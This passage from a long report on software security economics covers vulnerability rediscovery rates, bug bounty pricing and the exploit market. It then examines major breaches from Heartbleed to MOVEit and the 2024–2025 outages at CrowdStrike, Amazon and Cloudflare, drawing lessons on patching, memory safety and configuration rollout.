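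They also had no measure of how many people were looking, so reports could have fallen simply because researchers lost interest in OpenBSD, even with plenty of flaws left. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) give a reason to take this seriously in *Software Security Economics*. For Mozilla's software and for Tomcat, a program that runs websites, the number of security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them.

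Later data support the decline over a longer period. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues collected 263 OpenBSD flaws from 1998 to 2020 and 1,630 Firefox flaws from 2011 to 2020. They concluded that both programs become more secure with time, although newer code is not necessarily safer than older code. Firefox had almost ten times as many flaws per line as OpenBSD. Old code improves because people have had years to look for its mistakes, so a project that adds code quickly may not get safer overall.

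### How often two people find the same flaw

Rescorla estimated the chance of rediscovery indirectly, from the rate at which flaws ran out. Ozment counted the flaws in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 that the company credited to more than one finder, and got a rediscovery rate of just under 8%. Two larger counts published in 2017 gave very different answers.

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017), who worked at the American research institute RAND, obtained rare access to a private collection of 207 exploits for secret flaws. A group they call BUSBY had built up the collection between 2002 and 2016. Some BUSBY researchers had previously worked for governments, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. Ablon and Bogart checked which of the flaws somebody else had since made public. This happened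 to 5.76% of the stockpile in a typical year and 0.87% in a typical 90-day period, and to 40% over all 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average, and they found no feature of a flaw that predicted whether it would last.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used the records of four open-source projects instead. Of 2,679 flaws, nearly all rated high or critical, they found that at least two parties had independently reported 340, or 12.7%. The rate was 21.9% for the Android phone system, 14.0% for Firefox, 10.8% for Chrome and 3.5% for the OpenSSL encryption library. The OpenSSL figure rests on only 57 flaws and poor records. For instance, two groups found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other in 2014, but the project's own list credits only one.

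| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | 207 exploits in a private collection | 2,679 flaws reported to software projects |
| What counts as rediscovery | Someone else makes the flaw public | A second party reports the flaw, usually before the fix |
| Rate after about three months | 0.87% | 9.5% for Chrome, 20.2% for Android |
| Rate after a year | 5.76% | 10.2% for Chrome, 21.9% for Android |

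The gap exists partly because the flaws differ. BUSBY kept flaws that it could turn into reliable secret tools, and its researchers may have searched in places and with methods that ordinary bug hunters did not. People find many of the flaws they report to Google through automated testing. Google and outsiders often run similar tests, sometimes with the same tools, and so find the same flaws at about the same time. More than 60% of the repeat reports for Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report.

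The two studies also counted different events. Ablon and Bogart counted a secret flaw only when it became public, so their data would miss a second group that found it and also kept it secret. Herr and colleagues counted any second report, even when Google was one of the two finders, but they could see almost no reports made after a fix came out, because people then have no reason to report the flaw. Neither study could detect attackers who found a flaw and said nothing, and those attackers matter most in Rescorla's formula.

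The 5.76% also looks low beside another of Ablon and Bogart's results. Of the 127 exploits they could follow from the day of discovery, a quarter became public within about 18 months, or roughly 17% a year, which is within the range that Herr and colleagues found. The two results are compatible, because the 127 leave out flaws that will probably never become public, such as those in products nobody maintains any more, and the 5.76% covers old exploits that have already survived for years as well as new ones. But for a newly found flaw in software that people are still checking, 17% is probably the better guide, though a rough one because it comes from only 127 exploits.

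The higher estimate had to be corrected. The first version of the paper by Herr and colleagues put the rate at 15% to 20%, as The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported in July 2017. Within days, Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted two mistakes in *What You See Is What You Get*. Google's automatic testing system had filed many of the supposed duplicates in Chrome's records, and some others came from one person reporting the same flaw repeatedly. They also withdrew a claim that rediscovery of flaws held by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, might account for up to a third of the zero-days that defenders detected each year. Nobody outside the government knows what kinds of flaws the agency keeps. The figures above come from the corrected version.

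Governments care about these rates because they have to decide whether to report the flaws they find or keep them for spying. Trey Herr told CyberScoop that a rate this high meant agencies should keep fewer flaws or review each one more strictly. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, drew the opposite conclusion from the RAND figures. If rediscovery is rare, a fair review process would seldom vote to disclose, so the small number of disclosures did not prove that the process was biased. Clary noted, though, that the data leave out theft. That omission was serious because EternalBlue, an exploit for a Windows flaw that the NSA had kept secret, became public in April 2017 through theft rather than rediscovery.

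The Chrome and Android figures are the relevant ones for the 90-day deadline, because the flaws that researchers report to makers are more like the flaws in those figures than like the ones a private group stockpiles. If a fifth of serious Android flaws are found again by someone else within three months, a maker that takes the full 90 days to fix a flaw runs a real risk that someone else will find it first.

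### What bounties buy

A company that offers bounties pays researchers for the flaws they find, not for the hours they spend finding nothing. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) reports that over about three years Google paid roughly $580,000 for 501 Chrome flaws and Mozilla paid roughly $570,000 for 190 Firefox flaws. Researchers who earned these rewards found 28% of the flaws listed in Google's advisories in that period and 24% of those in Mozilla's. Each programme cost about as much as employing one more security engineer, who would probably have found far fewer flaws.

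Google received reports of 2.6 times as many flaws as Mozilla for almost the same money. Mozilla paid a flat $3,000 for each, while Google paid about $1,160 on average but could pay far more for an exceptional report. The three researchers thought the chance of a large prize attracted people even though the typical payment was small. Part of the difference may be that Chrome had more flaws to find, or more people looking.

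A natural experiment at Google gives more direct evidence that price matters. In July 2024 the company raised its rewards, by up to 200% for the most serious flaws. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) compared reports before and after the change and found more high-value flaws afterwards, both from experienced researchers who had shifted their attention and from strong newcomers. Google's programme is famous, though, and a small firm that raised its rewards might get a much smaller response. The result also makes falling counts in the depletion studies harder to interpret, because the number of flaws people report depends on what companies pay as well as on how many flaws exist.

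A researcher's main risk is reporting a flaw that someone else has already reported, because most programmes pay only for the first report. Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws were also found by someone else, as were 28.1% at the next level and 25.8% at the third. Easy flaws tend to be worth less than they look because other people are finding them too. Some participants respond by reporting the same flaw under several names. Companies also receive weak reports, which take little effort to send but take a skilled employee time to reject, and AI tools have since made this much worse.

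Bounty programmes also have to compete with buyers who want the flaw to stay unfixed. Most exploits on the government market sold for between $50,000 and $100,000, according to Ablon and Bogart, and very few for as much as $1 million. One firm told them that it charged three to five times the prices on the public list of Zerodium, a well-known exploit broker. Labour accounts for little of the price, since BUSBY typically needed 22 days to build a working exploit once it had found a suitable flaw. Buyers pay mostly for a scarce tool that nobody else knows about.

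A bounty does not have to match these prices. A bounty hunter usually has to show only that a flaw is real and serious, while an exploit buyer wants a tool that works reliably on many machines. Many researchers also would not sell to a broker, on principle or because they want public credit. But software makers have had to raise their bounties for the rarest flaws. Apple paid no bounties until 2016, when it invited a few researchers to a programme that paid up to $200,000. In 2019 it opened the programme to everyone and raised the maximum to $1 million.

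Researchers who look for bugs can get into legal trouble. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, even with good intentions. In August 2008 Boston's transit authority obtained a court order that stopped three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from giving a talk about flaws in its fare cards. Another judge lifted the order ten days later, after the conference had ended. Bounty programmes reduce this risk by stating in advance which systems people may test and promising not to sue those who follow the rules. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the act over good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, and researchers in other countries are subject to their own laws.

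## Flaws in shared software that led to mass breaches, 2014 to 2023

In spring 2014, researchers found a serious flaw in the software that encrypts much of the web, apparently before any attacker did. They told its maintainers privately, as coordinated disclosure requires, but millions of machines were still vulnerable when the flaw became public.

### Heartbleed: a missing length check

In March 2012 OpenSSL gained a feature that lets either end of a connection check that the other end is still there. One computer sends a short message and states how long it is, and the other sends the message back. OpenSSL did not compare the stated length with the real one. If the stated length was too large, the reply also contained whatever lay next to the message in memory, up to about 64 kilobytes at a time. That could include passwords or the private key a website uses to prove its identity. The patch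 added the missing check.

Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw on 21 March 2014, and Google told OpenSSL's maintainers on 1 April. The security firm Codenomicon found it independently the next day. When the maintainers learned that two groups had found the flaw, they decided to publish a patch, which came out on 7 April. A few large companies had known in advance, but some distributors of the Linux operating system had less than a day's notice. Other vendors, including Ubuntu and the network-equipment maker Cisco, had none.

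*The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, estimates that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable when the flaw was announced. At least 44 of the 100 most popular sites had been vulnerable. The range is an estimate because the scans began two days after the announcement, when many sites had already patched. The upper limit comes from the 60% of encrypted sites that supported the new feature, 91% of which ran affected types of server software. The lower limit comes from an earlier survey, in which about 33% of sites supported newer encryption standards that OpenSSL had introduced in the same version as the flaw, and 73% of those ran affected software.

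Those 100 sites all had the patch within 48 hours. Among the top million, 11% of encrypted sites were still vulnerable after two days and 3% after two months. But a patch does not help if an attacker already has the site's private key, so the owner also has to create a new key and replace the site's certificate, the digital document that vouches for it. Of the sites that were vulnerable on 9 April, 73% installed the patch within a month, but only 10% replaced their certificates. One in seven of the sites that replaced them kept the old key, which made the replacement useless. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations* (2014) found that, weeks after the announcement, 67% of vulnerable certificates of the most strictly vetted type had not been reissued.

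Durumeric and colleagues also tested whether warning operators led them to patch. They found contact addresses for the operators of about 150,000 vulnerable machines and e-mailed a randomly chosen half of the operators first. After eight days, 39.5% of that half had begun patching, compared with 26.8% of the others. All 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey had already known about Heartbleed. Most often, they still had vulnerable machines because they had missed some or did not control them.

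Traffic records from four networks contained no attempt to use the flaw before it was announced, and the first attempt came about 21 hours afterward. The records covered only some periods, so they cannot rule out earlier use. Few thefts were documented. Twelve customers of a Bitcoin exchange lost about $6,500, which they got back, and about 900 people's social insurance numbers were stolen from Canada's tax agency. The largest theft linked to the flaw was of 4.5 million patients' records from Community Health Systems, an American hospital company. The security firm TrustedSec traced that attack to Heartbleed, but Community Health Systems did not confirm it.

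The Heartbleed bug was in OpenSSL's heartbeat feature, which was meant for a different kind of connection. Websites did not need it, but OpenSSL turned it on by default. Durumeric and colleagues thought a code review would probably have caught the mistake. OpenSSL could hardly afford one, since it had one full-time employee and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Within weeks of the bug's disclosure, about a dozen technology companies promised money for OpenSSL and similar projects.

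### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

Windows computers share files and printers through a service that accepts requests from other machines. The oldest version of that service mishandled certain requests, so an attacker could run programs on the computer without a password. This made the flaw well suited to a worm.

The NSA discovered this flaw and built the EternalBlue exploit, which it used for more than five years, according to former officials who spoke to the Washington Post. After learning that its tools had been stolen, the agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May other attackers released WannaCry, a worm that used EternalBlue to spread, locked people's files and demanded payment. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea.

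WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the British National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), a report on the attack's effect on the National Health Service (NHS). The attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services. The worm locked devices at 34 of them. The other 46 shut down email and other systems, mostly as a precaution, because they had no clear advice. Five hospitals had to turn away some emergency patients. On the evening of the attack, a security researcher activated a "kill switch" that stopped the worm from locking more devices.

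The NHS's technology agency had sent trusts critical alerts in March and April telling them to patch. It had no power to enforce this, and the health department had no formal way to check whether trusts had done it. Before the attack, the agency had inspected the security of 88 trusts, and all 88 had failed. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which a patch was available, although press coverage blamed Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014. Trusts could also have kept the worm out by setting up their firewalls properly.

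The usual figure for the NHS's loss, £92 million, is a rough estimate from the Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018). Nobody had collected the actual costs, so the department assumed that the attack disrupted 1% of a week's care, worth £19 million. It estimated that computer support cost £0.5 million during the attack and £72 million afterwards, based on the size of each organisation and how badly the worm had affected it. A health minister still quoted the £92 million in a written answer to Parliament (Ahmed, *NHS*, 2025), which added that the department had no data on the total cost of cyber incidents to the NHS.

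NotPetya followed on 27 June 2017. Western governments attributed it to Russian military intelligence, whose hackers had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and hidden the worm in its updates. The worm got into firms that did business in Ukraine and spread through their networks using two exploits stolen from the NSA, one of them EternalBlue. It also used passwords it found on infected machines, which let it into computers that had the patch. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers.

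Tom Bossert, then the White House homeland security adviser, later confirmed to Wired an official estimate of more than $10 billion in damage worldwide. The six corporate losses Wired listed, the largest being $870 million at the drug company Merck, total about $2.3 billion. The rest would have to come from many smaller or unreported losses, and the White House never published its calculation. Some victims also had to fight insurers who called the attack an act of war.

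### Should governments keep flaws secret?

A few days after the Heartbleed announcement, Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about the flaw for two years. The agency denied it. Michael Daniel, the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, responded by describing how officials decide which flaws to disclose. He wrote that reporting every flaw would mean giving up intelligence that might stop a terrorist attack or the theft of American secrets, but that keeping a huge stockpile of secret flaws would leave Americans exposed. In November 2017 the White House published the rules for these decisions. Officials from several agencies consider how widely people use the software, how much harm the flaw could do, how likely others are to find it and how useful it is for spying.

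The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its review. That percentage does not show how long the agency used a flaw before reporting it. By this measure, even the flaw behind EternalBlue could count as disclosed, because the NSA eventually told Microsoft about it.

The rediscovery rates in the previous section suggest that five years is a long time to keep a flaw secret. At the 5.76% a year that Ablon and Bogart measured at RAND, the chance that someone makes a flaw public within five years is about one in four. At the 17% that fits newer flaws better, it is about three in five. Theft adds a different risk because a thief can take a whole collection of flaws at once, while rediscovery exposes them one at a time. Losses from theft are therefore correlated, like those from shared software.

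Microsoft's patch was 59 days old when WannaCry struck, so the NSA's defenders can argue that owners who ignored it were also at fault. But if the NSA had reported the flaw five years earlier, nearly every computer would have received the patch long before 2017. Windows XP would have received one too, because it had normal support until April 2014. Criminals could have studied the earlier patch and attacked people who were slow to install it, as Rescorla warned, but they would have had to build the exploit themselves.

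Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to a theft of Tomahawk missiles and called on governments to report flaws instead of stockpiling them. Microsoft had an interest in blaming the NSA, since the mistake was in Microsoft's code. EternalBlue is still strong evidence against keeping a flaw secret for years in software that almost everyone runs, including the government's own hospitals and suppliers. It is much weaker evidence against keeping a flaw secret in an obscure product that only a few targets use.

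### Equifax: how one flaw reached 51 databases

On 13 May 2017, attackers started stealing data from Equifax, an American company that keeps credit records on most US adults. They got in through Apache Struts, a free component for building web applications. A bug in Struts let outsiders run commands on servers that used it. Apache had published a patch on 7 March, and the US government's computer emergency team sent a warning the next day.

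On 10 March somebody had scanned Equifax's systems, found the flaw on a website where customers disputed errors in their credit reports, and confirmed that they could run commands there, but took nothing. GAO's *Data Protection* (2018) treats this as a separate incident from the theft in May. Its account of the breach relies mainly on Equifax's officials and the company's security consultant.

Equifax had forwarded the government's warning to its system administrators, but the mailing list was out of date, so the people responsible for the website did not receive it. A scan a week later missed the flaw. Fortune's *Equifax hack lasted for 76 days, compromised 148 million people* (2018) reports that the company had known about problems with its patching since a 2015 audit.

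These failures let the attackers into one website, which was connected to three databases. There they found a file of unencrypted usernames and passwords. Because Equifax had not separated its databases, these logins gave the attackers access to 48 more, all unrelated to the website. The attackers ran about 9,000 queries, far more than normal business required, but Equifax had set no limit on the number.

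Equifax had a device that inspected network traffic for signs of theft, but it could not read encrypted traffic because a certificate had expired. According to GAO, the certificate expired about 10 months before the breach. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) gives the total lapse as 19 months. In the report it announces, the committee's Republican staff found that more than 300 of the company's certificates had expired. After an administrator replaced the device's certificate on 29 July, the device began working again and the administrator noticed the intruders, who had been there for about 76 days.

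Equifax disclosed the breach on 7 September. It first estimated that the breach affected 143 million Americans, and later raised that to 148 million. In July 2019 the consumer regulator, the FTC (2019), announced that Equifax had agreed to pay at least $575 million, and possibly up to $700 million, to settle with regulators and 50 states and territories. US prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft in 2020.

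The House committee called the breach "entirely preventable". Installing the Struts patch would have stopped it on the first day. Even without the patch, separating the databases or storing passwords properly would probably have limited the attackers to three databases instead of 51. A working certificate might have exposed them within days. Every company that ran the affected versions of Struts had much the same flaw, but few lost nearly as much.

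### Log4Shell: nobody knew where the component was

Many Java programs use a free component called Log4j to keep logs, which are running records of what the programs do. In July 2013 a volunteer proposed a feature that let Log4j look up information from other systems while writing a log entry, and the maintainers accepted it. The feature did not restrict where the information could come from, so an attacker who could get text into a log could make Log4j fetch and run the attacker's code. Getting text into a log is often easy because programs record what their users type.

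An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba privately reported the Log4j flaw on 24 November 2021. Log4j's volunteers wrote the repair in public, as open-source projects usually do, and posted a test version on 6 December. Three days later a Chinese security firm described the flaw on social media. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by a panel of US officials and industry experts, calls it reasonable to suppose that the firm learned of the flaw from the test version, though the board could not confirm this. Attacks had begun by the time the official patch came out on 10 December. The flaw got the maximum score of 10 on the CVSS severity scale, and within days the network company Cloudflare was seeing 400 exploit attempts a second.

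The patch was easy to install for anyone who knew where Log4j was, but most organisations did not. The project had no list of its users. Log4j was inside thousands of other components, so a hospital or a bank might have it in a program bought from a supplier. Ordinary scanning tools often missed these buried copies. Google's engineers found that more than 17,000 packages in the main Java collection depended on the affected part of Log4j, most of them indirectly and often through a chain five components long. A firm that had bought a finished product also had to wait for the supplier's patch, and some firms disconnected machines from the network in the meantime.

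One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on the response, or about 16 people working full time for a year. Researchers found more flaws in Log4j, so administrators had to update again on 14, 18 and 28 December. The board reported that the work delayed other repairs and contributed to burnout.

The board found less exploitation than many experts had predicted and knew of no significant attacks on critical infrastructure. But it warned that there is no authoritative source for measuring exploitation, and that many organisations do not record it. Several firms had reported ransomware attacks through the flaw. In November 2022 US agencies disclosed that Iranian government hackers had used the flaw to enter a federal agency's network through a server that should have been patched in December 2021. The board expects vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or more.

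The board also asked whether anyone could have caught the flaw earlier. The maintainers thought automated testing would have missed it. The board concluded that an experienced reviewer could have found it in 2013, but that the volunteers lacked the resources for such a review. Finding it after release would still have led to the same scramble. The board therefore recommended funding and expert audits for important open-source projects, and better tools for listing each product's components.

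Government secrecy became an issue again after Alibaba reported the flaw. Since September 2021, Chinese law has required companies to report flaws in their own products to the government within 48 hours. News reports said the authorities had punished Alibaba for telling Apache first. The Chinese government did not answer the board's question about this. The board worried that such rules could give Beijing early access to unpatched flaws and discourage researchers from reporting them abroad.

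### MOVEit: the attackers found it first

Organisations use MOVEit Transfer, made by the American company Progress Software, to send large or sensitive files. Its website did not properly separate what a visitor typed from the commands it sent to its database, so an outsider could insert commands, get in without a password and take the stored files. Programmers have known about this kind of mistake, called SQL injection, since the late 1990s, and static analysis tools routinely look for it.

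A criminal group called Clop began exploiting the flaw on 27 May 2023, during a holiday weekend in the United States. Progress disclosed the flaw and released a patch on 31 May. By then Clop had taken files from many of its victims, and it threatened to publish them unless the owners paid. The consultancy Kroll found signs that the group had been testing the flaw since July 2021. If so, Clop kept the flaw secret for almost two years, and it could not have shown up in the rediscovery studies.

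Emsisoft, a security company, counted more than 2,700 organisations and more than 90 million people affected by the MOVEit breach. Many of these organisations had never used MOVEit. British Airways and the BBC lost staff data because their payroll provider, Zellis, used it. Hundreds of American colleges lost data because an organisation that handles student records used it. Coveware, which negotiates with ransomware groups, estimated that Clop would earn $75 million to $100 million from the attack. Nobody has measured the victims' total loss.

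Progress then had outside experts review the code, and they found more SQL injection flaws within days. A similar review a few years earlier might well have found the original flaw.

### What would have prevented the losses

| Case | Approximate age of the flaw at the patch | When attacks came | What would have helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | 2 years | 21 hours after the patch | Code review; warning suppliers earlier |
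| EternalBlue | More than 15 years | 59 days after the patch (WannaCry), 105 days (NotPetya) | Earlier disclosure; faster patching |
| Equifax (Struts) | 4 years | 3 days after the patch (first entry), 67 days (theft) | Faster patching; separate databases |
| Log4Shell | 8 years | The day before the official patch | Review before release; lists of components |
| MOVEit | At least 2 years | 4 days before the patch | Finding the flaw first |

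All five flaws were old. Three were in code that anyone could read, but few people with the right skills were looking at it.

Faster patching would have prevented the Equifax theft and most of the damage from WannaCry, since owners had about two months to act. It would have done less against NotPetya, which needed only one unpatched machine to start spreading through a network with stolen passwords, and it could not have saved MOVEit's first victims. Even a fast patch might not have kept out the first intruder at Equifax, who arrived three days after the patch was released.

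More bug-finding would have helped most with MOVEit and Log4Shell. It would not have helped with EternalBlue, because the NSA had already found the flaw and only needed to report it. If a reviewer had stopped the Log4j feature behind Log4Shell in 2013, nobody would have had to install a fix, but by 2021 even a perfect report left thousands of organisations searching for the component.

These five cases are famous because prevention failed. The list leaves out flaws that researchers reported and owners patched in time, so it cannot show how many breaches researchers have prevented.

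## Outages without an attacker: CrowdStrike, Amazon and Cloudflare

Every breach from Heartbleed to MOVEit needed someone to exploit the flaw. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers without an attacker, by sending them an update meant to help them detect attacks. In autumn 2025 Amazon and Cloudflare, which many other companies rely on to keep their websites running, caused large outages through their own mistakes. All three companies published detailed accounts of what went wrong.

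### CrowdStrike: 21 fields and 20 values

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of attack. Its sensor, the software installed on each machine, includes a driver that runs in the kernel, the core of Windows. Windows loads the driver early in start-up so that the driver can catch malicious software that launches before ordinary programs. If a driver in the kernel makes a serious memory error, Windows shuts down the whole machine.

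CrowdStrike updates the sensor's code by releasing new versions. Between versions, it sends out small files of patterns that describe how attackers behave, and the sensor compares these patterns with activity on the computer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of pattern introduced in the February 2024 version. The definition of this type listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

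The mismatch did no harm for months because CrowdStrike's staff put a wildcard in field 21 of every pattern they sent to customers in March and April. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor does not need to look at the corresponding value. The patterns in the 12 automated test cases also had a wildcard in field 21, so no test made the sensor look for a 21st value.

On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which had a real condition in field 21. An automatic validator passed the file because it was designed for a sensor that supplied 21 values. On customers' machines, the sensor tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20. It treated whatever came after the list in memory as the address of some text and tried to read from there. The address was not valid, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had written this part of the sensor in C++, which does not automatically stop a program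 from reading past the end of a list, and had not added a check.

CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024), published the same day as the full report, says that the sensor expected 20 fields and the update provided 21, which makes the July file sound like the mistake. According to the full report, however, the sensor's code supplied 20 values when 21 were needed, and CrowdStrike fixed the code to supply 21. The defect had therefore been on customers' machines since they installed the February version, and the July file activated it.

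CrowdStrike sent out the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* (2024). Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, many of them at hospitals and airlines. Withdrawing the file did little for machines that had already crashed, because they loaded the driver when they restarted and usually crashed again before they could download a corrected file. Someone had to start each one in a recovery mode and delete the bad file by hand, and if the disk was encrypted they also needed its recovery key. About 99% of the usual number of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the outage began.

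Parametrix, a company that models and insures cloud outages, estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost $5.4 billion. This widely repeated figure covers only direct losses to Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft. It excludes smaller firms, public bodies and everyone outside the United States, so the worldwide loss must have been higher. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled 7,000 flights, puts its own loss at $550 million, about a tenth of the Parametrix total.

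Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia court in October 2024, alleging that it released the update "without staged deployments" and with hardly any testing (CRN, *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*). In May 2025 a judge allowed Delta to try to prove gross negligence, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness (Reuters, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). The judge pointed to Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. CrowdStrike blames Delta's slow recovery on the airline's outdated systems. The two sides were still gathering evidence when CrowdStrike reported its results for the quarter to 30 April 2026.

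Other plaintiffs have had less success. A federal court dismissed airline passengers' suit against CrowdStrike, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026. A suit by investors failed in January 2026. According to that quarterly report and CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, the outage had cost the company about $196 million after insurance by the end of April 2026. That is less than 4% of Parametrix's estimate of the Fortune 500's losses.

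### Amazon: an old plan over a new one

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other firms. At 06:48 UTC on 20 October 2025, customers could no longer connect to DynamoDB, a database service, in AWS's Northern Virginia region. DynamoDB's entry had become empty in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that turns names into the numeric addresses computers use.

Amazon changes these entries constantly as it adds machines and removes broken ones. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that one program, the planner, draws up lists of addresses, which Amazon calls plans, and another, the enactor, copies each plan into the directory. Three copies of the enactor run independently in separate locations, so the work continues if one fails.

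That night one enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays. Meanwhile the planner produced many newer plans, and another enactor applied one of them. The delayed enactor then overwrote that plan with its old one, because it did not repeat its check. Just then the faster enactor was deleting plans far older than its own, including the old plan that had just come into use. The deletion removed all the addresses and left every enactor unable to apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

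This is a race condition, a defect in which the result depends on which of several processes acts first. Ariane 5's spare unit failed because it was identical to the active one. Amazon's spare enactors worked, but two of them interfered with each other, so the redundancy made this failure possible.

Engineers restored the directory after about two hours and forty minutes, but other failures prolonged the outage. While DynamoDB was down, the system that manages Amazon's physical servers had gradually lost its registrations with them. It then tried to re-register so many at once that the attempts expired before it could finish, and it kept starting over. The engineers had no established procedure for this. Later, a monitoring system took healthy equipment out of service because it tested new machines before their network settings had arrived. Most services were normal by 21:20 UTC, about fourteen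 and a half hours after the outage began.

The outage also spread beyond Virginia. Some customers around the world could not log in to Redshift, another Amazon database product, for a time because a defect made it look up user accounts in the Virginia region. The messaging service Signal was out for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). Customers who kept live copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies. Afterwards, Amazon switched off the planner and enactors worldwide until it had fixed the race condition.

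### Cloudflare: a file that grew too long

Many websites put Cloudflare's network between themselves and their visitors to speed up pages and block attacks. On 18 November 2025, at about 11:20 UTC, many of those visitors began to see error pages.

Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to a change in database permissions that began at 11:05. One of its programs regularly requests a list of "features" from the database, the traits that a machine-learning model uses to tell automated visitors, or bots, from people. The request did not specify which part of the database to search, so after the change it returned duplicates, and the list grew from about 60 features to more than 200. The program that handles web traffic had set aside memory for 200 features, and it stopped when it received the longer list.

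Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack because the network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal error. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate systems, went down too. The failures came and went because the company was introducing the permission change gradually and rebuilding the file every five minutes, so each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it. Engineers found the cause, replaced the file with an older one, and had most traffic flowing by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

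Some organisations routed around Cloudflare during the outage, which could also remove its protection and expose them to attack. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for them to ask afterwards, such as who had approved the routing changes and whether there was a plan to undo them.

### What memory-safe languages prevent

The Cloudflare program that stopped was written in Rust, a memory-safe language. In C or C++, a program can read or write outside the memory that holds its data unless the programmer prevents it. Heartbleed and the CrowdStrike crash both came from reading past the end of that memory. Memory-safe languages, which also include Java and Python, have built-in checks that prevent this. Microsoft and Google's Chrome team have each attributed about 70% of their serious vulnerabilities to memory errors.

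The usual result of a failed check, however, is that the program stops. This prevents an attacker from reading neighbouring memory, but users lose the service. If CrowdStrike had written its driver in Rust, an attempt to read the 21st item in a list of 20 would normally have halted the driver, and halting a driver in the kernel can still crash Windows. To keep the machine running, a programmer would have had to write the driver so that it skipped a pattern it could not read. The Ariane 5 board had asked for the same kind of fallback in the rocket's sensors.

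Cloudflare's Rust code made no memory error. It detected that the list was too long and returned an error. The next step called "unwrap", which takes the result if there is one and otherwise stops the program. Rust requires programmers to decide how to handle a possible error, but it allows them to choose stopping the program.

Some customers were still on an older version of the program, which Cloudflare had written mainly in Lua rather than Rust. It kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots would have turned away real people. Hackaday's *How One Uncaught Rust Exception Took Out Cloudflare* (2025) is therefore too generous in crediting the older version with handling the error cleanly. Sites without such rules were unaffected, though, so the old version was clearly better for them.

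The reverse happened on 5 December 2025, when a mistake in the old Lua code caused a shorter outage and the Rust version kept working. Rust's stricter rules prevent that kind of mistake, so the language mattered in December, although sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025) argues that it made no difference and that the real defect both times was the lack of a safe way to carry on after an error. Such a fallback would have helped both times.

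Memory safety also does not stop a program from following instructions that are valid but wrong. Log4j and Apache Struts are both written in Java, a memory-safe language, yet their flaws let attackers in. Memory safety would not have prevented Amazon's outage either, because the two enactors were separate programs and neither made a memory error.

### Configuration that moves faster than code

CrowdStrike tested each new version of the sensor at length, installed it on its own machines first and then released it in stages. But according to TechTarget, the pattern files went out to customers after an automatic check, and the July file reached all customers at once. Microsoft's certification of the driver had a similar gap. Its tests used the pattern files that were current at the time, so they could not cover a file that CrowdStrike wrote months later.

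CrowdStrike correctly stresses in its report that the files are configuration data and "not code or a kernel driver". But the July file determined which part of memory the driver tried to read, so a mistake in it could crash Windows as easily as a mistake in the code. Testing a program that depends on configuration files covers only the configurations used in the tests.

Cloudflare also sent its feature file to the whole network every few minutes without the checks it applies to files from customers. After the outage it promised to check its own files as strictly. It had made the permission change gradually, but the damage spread through a file that went everywhere at once. Releasing a change slowly gives little protection if its effects can spread quickly.

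Amazon's outage fits this pattern less well, because the mistake was in code that was already running and no new release triggered it. But address plans are configuration too, and Amazon's system replaced them continually, relying on a check made once at the start. A rule against deleting the plan in use would have prevented the outage.

These companies had good reasons to move quickly. Bots and attackers change their methods within hours, and a directory that still lists a broken machine sends customers to it. Testing every configuration file as thoroughly as a new version of the program would make many files useless by the time they arrived.

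### Staged release and what it costs

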